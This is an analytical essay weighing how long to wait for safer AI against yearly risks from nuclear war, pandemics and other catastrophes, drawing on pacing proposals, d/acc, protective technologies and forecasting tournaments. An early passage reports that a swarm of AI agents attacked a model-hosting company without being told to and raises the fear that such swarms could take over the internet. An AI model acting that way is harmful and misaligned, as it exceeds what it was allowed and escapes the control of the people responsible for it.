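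In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the danger that AI will soon automate AI research and improve too fast for people to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement doesn't mention nuclear war, pandemics or any other non-AI danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one signatory, a Google employee, who thought pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

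Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

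Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, McAleese's straight line is wrong in an important way, because a year of waiting reduces risk more when the dangerous systems are close. Amodei does not measure how much more. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he would do with the time, including work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

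Dario Amodei treats bioterrorism as a danger that AI could increase, and therefore as a reason to build AI carefully. He opposes stopping because AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and because authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed principles for legislation instead. Under one of them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

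The other risks are a weak reason to oppose delays of this length. At the yearly rate implied by McAleese's figures, two extra years would add less than 0.2 percentage points of risk, and a 90-day wait about 0.02. Even if the other risks were 1% a year, two years would add about two points. Amodei needs a much smaller gain in safety to justify his proposal than MIRI needs to justify a moratorium lasting generations.

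In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei claims without argument that careful work can make the risk very small. He also says that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by competing for the lead. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, wants more than a slowdown. He wrote in a social media post, quoted by Common Dreams, that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned.

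Governments may not allow either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have since taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline would not slow AI development.

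## The case for reducing the other risks directly

Governments can reduce the danger that nuclear war and engineered pandemics add each year. Better air filters, for example, would make a pandemic less deadly whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2080. People who want to hurry AI and people who want to delay it usually treat that yearly danger as fixed, which leaves only the choice of how many such years to accept. Those who favor reducing the other risks directly see the speed of AI development as a poor tool for managing nuclear or biological risk, because its effect on those dangers is uncertain and AI brings a large risk of its own.

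### Getting the protection first

Differential technological development began as an alternative to bans. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial value, especially if it needs no rare materials or big factories, and that a single breach of a ban on the most dangerous technologies could be fatal. He thought people have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so in biology he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons. He also recommended cheap direct measures, such as more money for tracking asteroids.

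The same paper supports the case for speed, since Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote. Accepting the principle therefore doesn't settle what to do about AI. Someone unsure whether advanced AI is mainly a protection or a danger can still favour narrower protections, whose effects are easier to predict.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They later published it in a journal under the name *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They recommend three kinds of risk-reducing technology:

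- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. The electronic locks that the United States began adding to nuclear weapons in the 1960s are an example.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine does.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

They conclude that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change when it arrives, which is a modest claim.

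*Differential Technology Development* reviews past attempts to restrain technology. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single authority can decide and enforce. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition. Recreational drugs meet none and remain widespread after decades of prohibition. By these standards, dangerous biology may be harder to restrain than advanced AI. Many companies and states want advanced AI, but training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, whereas a small laboratory can alter a virus. Protection therefore matters more in biology, where restraint is less likely to hold.

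Sandberg adds that having many independent decision-makers helps protective work but makes restraint harder. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is worth doing. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Likewise, if 20 funders each have a 5% chance of backing a good vaccine project, it has about a 64% chance of being funded, even though nearly all of them turn it down.

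### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political programme in his essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared humanity to a traveller at a fork in the road with a bear behind him. The traveller can't stand still, but one of the roads leads somewhere terrible.

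Buterin calls the programme d/acc. The "d" covers several words, including defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, explains it by asking what would happen if people dropped one part:

- Without the emphasis on defence, disaster remains a constant threat, and somebody may offer protection and then rule permanently.
- Without decentralization, the authority that is supposed to keep people safe can become a danger itself.
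- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and those who cheat on the slowdown get ahead.

Buterin differs on the second point from Bostrom, who in 2002 listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would help governments enforce rules. Buterin wants protections that people can use without giving more power to a central authority. That rules out some effective measures, but it also avoids raising the risk of permanent tyranny to reduce the risk of extinction.

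Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that protective technology would be a good plan if humanity had fifty years, but argued that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time. In response, Buterin proposed legal liability, preferably for the people who use AI systems, and, according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher (2025), a hardware mechanism that could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% in a "soft pause". The best-known supporter of defensive acceleration therefore also wants some way to slow AI in an emergency.

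### Protections and their present state

Clean indoor air would help against any airborne disease, including one nobody has identified. Engineers measure ventilation by how many times an hour clean air replaces the air in a room. Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room* puts a typical house at about 0.5 changes an hour, an office at perhaps 1.5, and hospitals and aircraft at 10 to 20. After COVID-19, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set a target of five changes an hour for all buildings. Most are far below it, and heating or cooling enough outside air to reach it would be expensive.

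Lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates viruses in the air, may be cheaper. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* estimates that one $500 lamp in a 30-square-metre room would be equivalent to about ten air changes an hour, averaged over 11,000 hours of use. Another analyst, who assumed a $2,500 lamp, reached a less favourable result. The ten-air-change estimate comes from modelling software, so it doesn't show how many infections the lamp would prevent in a real building. The $500 price comes from one company, whose staff were the guests on the Complex Systems podcast.

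DNA-synthesis screening is meant to prevent attacks. Laboratories order stretches of DNA online, and suppliers that check the orders can refuse any that match a dangerous pathogen. Sandberg says screening has to go beyond comparing orders with lists of known pathogens, because a list can't include something nobody has made before. Benchtop machines create another gap because buyers can use them to make DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

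Pathogen surveillance gives people more time to respond. Public health agencies already test wastewater for familiar viruses such as those that cause polio and COVID-19. Finding an unfamiliar one is harder, because the laboratory has to read the genetic material in a sample without knowing what to look for.

Protective equipment reduces infections between the first warning of a pandemic and the first vaccine. Good masks work even against a virus that nobody has studied, so the people who run power stations, hospitals and food deliveries can keep working. Many countries ran short of masks in early 2020. Stockpiles need steady funding because equipment expires, but politicians can easily cut that funding in years without a pandemic.

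These measures are more effective in combination. In a hypothetical outbreak, each infected person passes the virus to three others. If cleaner air halves that number and masks and isolation cut it by a further 40%, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042, when people carry air testers updated for each new virus. Air filtration has already slowed the spread, so the outbreak ends within two months even though only about 60% of people follow the basic precautions.

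Smoke from a nuclear war, or dust from an asteroid impact or supervolcano, could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Storing several years of food for everyone would be very expensive. The alternatives, known as resilient foods, include moving cold-tolerant crops to new areas, growing seaweed, and feeding microbes on natural gas to make protein. The seaweed and microbial protein industries are small today, and a government would have to expand them very quickly while trade was collapsing. After a nuclear war, resilient foods could prevent a famine that might otherwise kill far more people than the explosions.

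Preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on invention, although technology can help if people use it properly. Military commanders, for example, resented the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. Sandberg reports that the introduction of these locks lagged for years, and some of the codes may have been all zeros.

### How a disaster could damage AI governance

Ord estimates that nuclear war and climate change pose only small direct risks to humanity's survival. They could still do serious harm by making AI harder to govern. McAleese argues that agreements between countries and between AI companies may need a peaceful world, so people should use peacetime to adopt the plans that need the most cooperation. Climate change could cause conflicts over water and other resources. It could also make people desperate enough to try any technology that promised relief, which would leave little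 support for slowing AI.

A war between countries that had agreed to limit AI would keep out each other's inspectors. Emergency powers would also allow both governments to take over private data centres and keep their AI work secret. Officials who thought a system was unsafe might use it anyway because they were more afraid of losing the war. The emergency powers might also outlast the war, which would leave a few people in control of advanced AI with little oversight.

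Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe even without a war, and notes that governments usually exempt them from safety rules. A war would move more AI work into the military, where those rules usually don't apply.

The Second World War is the clearest historical support for this fear. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project brought the atomic bomb forward by at least a decade, and that the Apollo programme did the same for the Moon landing. The Apollo case suggests that rivalry can speed up a technology without open war. Both projects used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. AI companies already spend heavily, so a war might accelerate AI less than the Second World War accelerated the bomb. But it could still remove the safety testing that slows deployment.

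A war could also halt production of advanced chips, since Taiwan makes most of them and could be blockaded or invaded. That would slow AI progress at first, but countries that lost access to Taiwan's chips might respond by building their own factories. Governments have a chance of tracking advanced chips now because so few factories make them. More factories in more countries would make monitoring harder, and Buterin's hardware pause would be harder to carry out.

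A pandemic would damage AI governance mainly by reducing public trust. Buterin argues that compulsory distancing and vaccination during COVID-19 caused a political backlash that could last for decades. He also criticizes the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. Governments and international bodies that lose trust this way may struggle to persuade people to accept strict rules on AI, particularly if most people can't see the danger.

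### When disaster leads to restraint

Disasters might also slow AI development or persuade governments to control it. A nuclear war could destroy data centres and power stations, and a depression could end the investment that pays for them. But the extra time would be less useful than an equally long delay without a disaster, because safety researchers would lose their computers and funding too.

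Governments have often restricted weapons only after seeing what they do. The use of poison gas in the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The 1995 agreement to ban blinding laser weapons was an exception. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross, which called it the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield. If governments usually wait to see the harm, a visible disaster involving AI or biology might do more to bring about restrictions than years of warnings.

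War doesn't always lead to restraint. The Second World War led to the United Nations, but plans to put atomic weapons under international control failed and an arms race began. Banning gas was also comparatively easy, because armies had other weapons and gas had few peaceful benefits. Governments that expected advanced AI to bring them wealth and military power would give up much more by restricting it.

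COVID-19 is evidence on both sides. Scientists produced powerful vaccines within a year, which shows how quickly people can develop protection when the underlying research already exists. But Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the disease was about as bad as it could be politically because it was only moderately deadly. He thinks people would have ignored a disease no worse than flu, and would have quickly agreed to close everything if it had killed 45% of those infected. With COVID-19, they argued over how seriously to take it. A moderate AI disaster might cause a similar argument. The pandemic also didn't stop AI progress, since OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020.

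These cases are too few to give a probability, and most concern weapons rather than a technology with many civilian uses. But they suggest that a war between the leading AI powers would be especially damaging, because it would both end cooperation and speed up military work. The effect of a pandemic or a climate shock is harder to predict. Hoping for a disaster as a route to regulation would be reckless, since nobody can choose its size or what people learn from it.

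### More time for AI safety

The estimates McAleese uses give a rough idea of how much longer people could wait for safer AI if the other risks fell, though he doesn't calculate this himself. The new technologies he counts add about 0.09% risk a year, so waiting eleven years adds roughly one percentage point. If governments halved the yearly rate, people could wait 22 years for the same added risk.

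Reducing the other risks directly can change which AI strategy is best. One example is the earlier invented choice between a fast strategy (5 years, 12% AI risk) and a slow one (25 years, 8% AI risk), which assumes that if AI arrives safely, it ends the other risks.

| Yearly risk from other sources | Chance of survival, fast strategy | Chance of survival, slow strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 87% | 85% |
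| 0.15% | 87% | 89% |

Reducing the risk from the higher rate to the lower one changes the better strategy from fast to slow. Someone who prefers a slow approach to AI therefore has a strong reason to support work on pandemics and nuclear war.

Reducing the other risks helps even if AI isn't delayed for longer. In the earlier example, with other risks of 0.1% a year, the safest delay was about 38 years and the total risk over the whole period, including the launch, was about 4.6%. Halving the other risks extends the safest delay to about 44 years and lowers the total to about 2.6%. If people still launched AI after 38 years, the total would be about 2.8%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from reducing the other risks rather than from the longer delay.

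However, known protections can't remove every danger, and unforeseen technologies make up much of McAleese's 8% estimate. Even eliminating engineered pandemics would lower it only to about 5%. Actual protections would lower it less, especially if MIRI is right that biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

### Telling protection from danger

Inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do. Sandberg recalls that when somebody asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. Experts can also miss a military use. In the 1960s Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no important use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop stealth bombers.

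Some protections create risks of their own. Scientists have proposed vaccines that would spread from animal to animal, which could cheaply stop a disease before it reached people. But the methods for making a harmless virus spread might also help someone make a harmful one. Sandberg suggests looking for a substitute, such as a vaccine that does the same job without a virus to carry it.

*Beyond defensive technology* points out that a new technology can upset the balance between rivals, whether it is offensive or defensive. It may help the stronger side or the weaker one, and make attacks more or less worthwhile. A defence against nuclear missiles, for example, could save millions of lives in a war, but a rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate might build more missiles or strike before the defence was ready.

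This objection is much weaker against some protections than others. Sandberg says effects are easiest to foresee when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. They are hardest to foresee for technologies with many uses. Masks, air filters and emergency food have few uses in an attack. A well-protected government might be slightly more willing to release a virus, but that danger seems small compared with the lives these measures could save. Advanced AI is much less predictable as a protection because it has so many uses. For AI, Sandberg thinks the principle clearly favours developing safety methods before very powerful systems arrive.

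### Who pays for protection

A restaurant owner who installs an air-cleaning lamp protects the customers and everyone they would otherwise infect, but can't charge most of those people. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and markets supply too little of it. Bostrom called reducing existential risk a global public good, since every country benefits whether or not it pays. Future generations are among those with the most at stake, and they can't pay.

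Solar power shows that public support can overcome this problem. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about 11% of its starting level. Sandberg attributes the decline to persistent investment while solar power was too expensive to compete. Governments could do the same for lamps, masks and rapid tests by buying large quantities early. This approach would be harder for emergency food, which has few customers in normal times.

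Private supporters have begun to help companies that build defensive technology. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, created a programme for them, with an option to invest $250,000 in each. Companies need customers, so this suits a better air filter more than a stockpile that everybody hopes never to use. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* questions whether Buterin's approach would last. The approach relies on people who choose to build protective technology and on a community that honours them for it, and both would have to persist for generations, even when other work paid better. Laws and public budgets would be more dependable than a shared culture, but they would also give the state more of the central role that Buterin distrusts.

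Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that the body responsible for maintaining the international ban on biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. That figure excludes domestic biodefence, on which governments spend far more. Comparing how neglected nuclear, biological and AI risks are would require current spending totals for each, counted in the same way, and an estimate of how much risk another million dollars would remove.

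Money and attention spent on other risks might do more good if spent on AI. On the estimates McAleese uses, eliminating this century's existential risk from nuclear war would be worth about five weeks of alignment research, and eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics a little over three years. Someone who accepted these figures and could work equally well on anything would have a strong case for choosing AI first. The case for working on nuclear war would then rest mainly on preserving the cooperation that AI governance needs, or on preventing mass death short of extinction.

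The comparison depends heavily on a guess about how much AI risk a year of alignment research removes, and it leaves out what each kind of work costs. If a year of research removed only a tenth as much risk as McAleese supposes, ending the risk from engineered pandemics would be worth more than thirty years of alignment research. People also can't switch freely between fields. An epidemiologist or an arms-control negotiator may achieve far more in their own work than in AI safety. Some measures also reduce more than one risk. For example, screening DNA orders would help to stop attackers whether or not they had used AI to design a pathogen.

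## How likely the other catastrophes are

Most work weighing the wait for safer AI against exposure to other dangers has so far used the figures in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). His estimates for everything except AI add up to about 9% over a century, or roughly 0.09% a year if the risk is constant. Engineered pandemics, unforeseen human-made dangers and a mixed category of other human-made dangers make up 96% of that total. Ord puts the risk over the century from nuclear war and from climate change, which most people would name first, at 1 in 1,000 each.

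### Ord's judgement

Ord estimated the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from each danger by judging the evidence himself, without a model. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. A commenter suggested that it might come from rounding. If Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten, his figures could be off by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2, regardless of the quality of the evidence.

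The mixed group contains dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Dystopias may not belong on the non-AI side, since AI could be what makes one permanent. The mixed group and the unforeseen dangers together make up nearly 60% of the non-AI total, and there is hardly any data on either. Without them, Ord's yearly rate would fall from 0.09% to just under 0.04%.

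In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord left the figures unchanged but said which way the risks had moved. He said climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst path scientists had modelled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Lower emissions made the world safer, whereas the narrower range showed that extreme warming had always been less likely than people feared.

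He thought nuclear risk had risen and the picture for pandemics was mixed. Scientists had produced COVID-19 vaccines sooner than most experts expected, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. None of this changed his numbers, because he had rounded most of them to a power of ten. Figures this coarse can't show how the risk changes from year to year, since nuclear risk could double and still round to 1 in 1,000.

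### What survival so far can tell us

The evidence on natural disasters is better than one person's judgement. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were *p*, the chance of lasting that long would be (1 − *p*)^200,000. That chance is less than one in a million if *p* is 1 in 14,000, and about 10% if *p* is 1 in 87,000. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) therefore concludes that the true yearly rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

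The same reasoning applied to the genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, gives a probable upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. This is close to Ord's estimate for all natural disasters. He puts the risk from asteroids far lower, at 1 in 1,000,000 a century, according to McAleese.

Our survival may be less informative than it looks, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this effect and thought it unlikely to change the result much. We can also check the result against other mammal species, whose extinction we could have observed. They typically last around a million years.

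The method works only for dangers that have stayed much the same for a very long time. It gives no limit for nuclear war or engineered pathogens, and only a loose one for natural pandemics, since air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread. It also covers only extinction, so humanity would count as having survived a disaster that killed half of all people 70,000 years ago.

The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the American research organization RAND prepared for the US government under a 2022 law, covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers expected human activity to increase the first four risks over the coming decade, and the risks from asteroids and volcanoes to stay about the same. The report does not combine the six risks into one overall probability. That is defensible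 for emergency planning, but it means the report doesn't provide a background rate for anyone deciding how long to wait for AI.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, shared their reasons and tried to change each other's minds.

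Nobody will know for decades how accurate a forecast for 2100 was, so the organizers could not reward accuracy directly. Hadshar explains that they instead rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method they call reciprocal scoring. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage in predicting forecasts came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

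The tournament's organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts beside Ord's figures, which cover existential catastrophe and so also include permanent collapse and dystopia. The yearly rate, in brackets, is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), where *P* is the probability over the whole period and *n* is the number of years, which is 100 for Ord and 78 for the tournament. The table gives no yearly rate for AI because much of its risk comes from a single transition.

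| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% (0.001%) | 0.55% (0.007%) | 0.074% (0.0009%) | 8% (0.11%) | 4% (0.05%) |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% (0.034%) | 1% (0.013%) | 0.01% (0.0001%) | 3% (0.039%) | 0.8% (0.010%) |
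| Natural pathogens | 0.01% (0.0001%) | 0.01% (0.0001%) | 0.0018% (0.00002%) | 0.85% (0.011%) | 1% (0.013%) |
| Other natural disasters | 0.01% (0.0001%) | – | 0.0043% (0.00006%) | – | 0.05% (0.0006%) |
| Climate change | 0.1% (0.001%) | – | – | – | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% (0.001%) | – | – | – | – |
| Other human-made dangers | 2% (0.020%) | – | – | – | – |
| Unforeseen dangers | 3.3% (0.034%) | – | – | – | – |
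| Sum of the above | 9% (0.09%) | 1.6% (0.020%) | 0.09% (0.0012%) | 12% (0.16%) | 6% (0.08%) |
| AI, for comparison | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.1% |

The sums for the tournament are rough, because adding medians gives only an approximate total and the forecasters did not estimate every danger. Participants also estimated the overall risk of extinction, including from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts this at 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Subtracting the AI estimates would leave about 3% and 0.6%, well above the sums in the table. Even so, the non-AI rate would be only about 0.04% a year for the experts and 0.008% for the superforecasters.

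Forecasters disagree about which dangers are most likely, as well as about how likely each one is. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. The experts thought engineered pathogens were slightly more likely to do so than nuclear war, but their pathogen estimates come from seven people and their nuclear estimates from thirteen.

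*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion and cash incentives did not materially move either side. This may partly reflect how the debate worked. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered hasty notes and long waits for replies, and one wished for calls. The experts also weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement pays unusual attention to existential risk.

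Results since then haven't shown which group to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts had given AI a 21% chance of reaching the score it achieved on a mathematics test, and superforecasters 9%. The estimates in the table's AI row may therefore be too low, particularly the superforecasters', but these results are little help in judging the estimates for nuclear war or pandemics.

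Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. A reader of the tournament report noticed that members of the public gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in a million, than when it used percentages. Practiced forecasters are probably less affected by the format, though nobody had tested that. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted 10 out of 161 tournament participants who put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at exactly zero.

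### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, which is reassuring but too short a time to show that the yearly rate of catastrophe is low. Under the rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, something that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly rate below 3/*n*. The forecasters had 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, which gives an upper limit of about 3.9% a year. That history is compatible with a true rate of 0.1%, which would mean a 5% chance of catastrophe over fifty years, and with a true rate of 3%, which would mean a 78% chance.

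Many forecasters looked at near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, to estimate the risk of nuclear war. But they had to judge which incidents count and how close each came to nuclear war. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles and aircraft and then agreed to a ceasefire. One forecaster could treat this as a near miss and another as evidence that deterrence works.

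The disagreement over extinction is more about what would follow a war. The experts' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for nuclear extinction was more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that the two groups differed over nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Forecasters who considered extinction very unlikely pointed out that most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic.

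In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The survey included more nuclear experts than the tournament and asked about a smaller disaster. The median estimate was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, or about 0.26% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the US public estimated 10%.

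Their answers also show why a constant rate is a simplification. The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. The median expert also expected a package of six government policies, including a secure communications network between leaders and reviews of safeguards against accidental launch, to halve the risk, but gave the communications network only a 15% chance of going ahead.

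Earlier surveys produced higher estimates. Williams and colleagues recount that in 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack occurred, but this is only mild evidence against their estimate, which implied an 80% chance of that outcome. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* collected forecasts during the first year of the invasion that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, about three times the yearly rate of nuclear catastrophe implied by the tournament experts' forecasts.

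Forecasters can disagree widely when the question is more specific. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. Their highest estimate was about four million times their lowest. The Carnegie researchers then held three workshops with 36 experts. They described hypothetical crises that had killed 25 people and asked for the chance that each would escalate, step by step, to a nuclear attack on a US state. They found very high uncertainty and traced it mainly to disagreements about how escalation works. Adding forecasters would not remove that kind of uncertainty.

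Arms control has weakened since most of these people made their estimates. In his 2024 talk, Ord noted that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. He also expected a new arms race if New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended without a replacement. It expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but an informal promise of this kind doesn't provide for inspections.

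More warheads would make a nuclear war worse, whether or not they made one more likely. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, partly because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with existing arsenals could kill everyone. A large build-up would weaken that reason. The superforecasters had already allowed for growth from about 12,700 warheads worldwide in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040, so the end of New START justifies a higher estimate only if arsenals grow much faster than that.

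### Pandemics and mirror bacteria

There is more historical evidence on natural pandemics. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that teams in the tournament most often estimated that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years. COVID-19 was well below that threshold, killing about 0.3% of the world's population by Ord's figure of more than 25 million deaths. If that historical rate continued, the chance of such a disease by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. Experts gave a median of about 8% and superforecasters under 4%, mainly because they expected medicine and public health to keep improving. Faster travel and ageing populations could offset part of that improvement.

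The past is a much weaker guide to the risk from engineered pathogens, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon. Forecasters who gave low estimates doubted that a government would want a weapon it couldn't aim. Those who gave higher ones thought cheaper technology would give more people access to pathogens, including a few who wanted to kill indiscriminately.

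The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of a route to mass death that the questions didn't cover. The organizers also kept the largest pathogen risks out of the team discussions in case somebody came up with a dangerous idea, so there is no written reasoning to examine.

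*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for a less extreme event, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, and it was higher if language models gained certain skills. An epidemic of that size would be a disaster but far short of a global catastrophe, so the 0.3% can't be used as the background rate.

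Scientists are beginning to identify some of the unforeseen dangers. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in existing life. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognize molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards creating mirror life themselves.

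Nobody could build a mirror bacterium at the time, and the group thought doing so was at least a decade away. Sceptics doubt that one would find enough to eat in a world of ordinary molecules. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that engineers could adapt the bacterium to use others. At meetings in 2025, researchers argued over which steps towards a mirror bacterium to restrict, because individual mirror molecules might make long-lasting medicines. Nobody has a credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe yet. Mirror bacteria add almost nothing to the yearly risk now, but they could add much more later if researchers went ahead, so the average risk per year might be higher over a long wait for AI than over a short one.

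### Whether the estimates are too high

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks people who write about existential risk routinely overstate it. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series of essays on his blog, he examines the evidence behind well-known estimates. He often finds good evidence that something harmful could happen but very little that it could end humanity. Climate change is an easy case for him, since even Ord struggles to describe how it would kill everyone. Thorstad argues similarly that, to end humanity, a pathogen would have to be extremely lethal and extremely contagious, defeat every public health measure and reach isolated communities. Many specialists doubt that anyone could make one.

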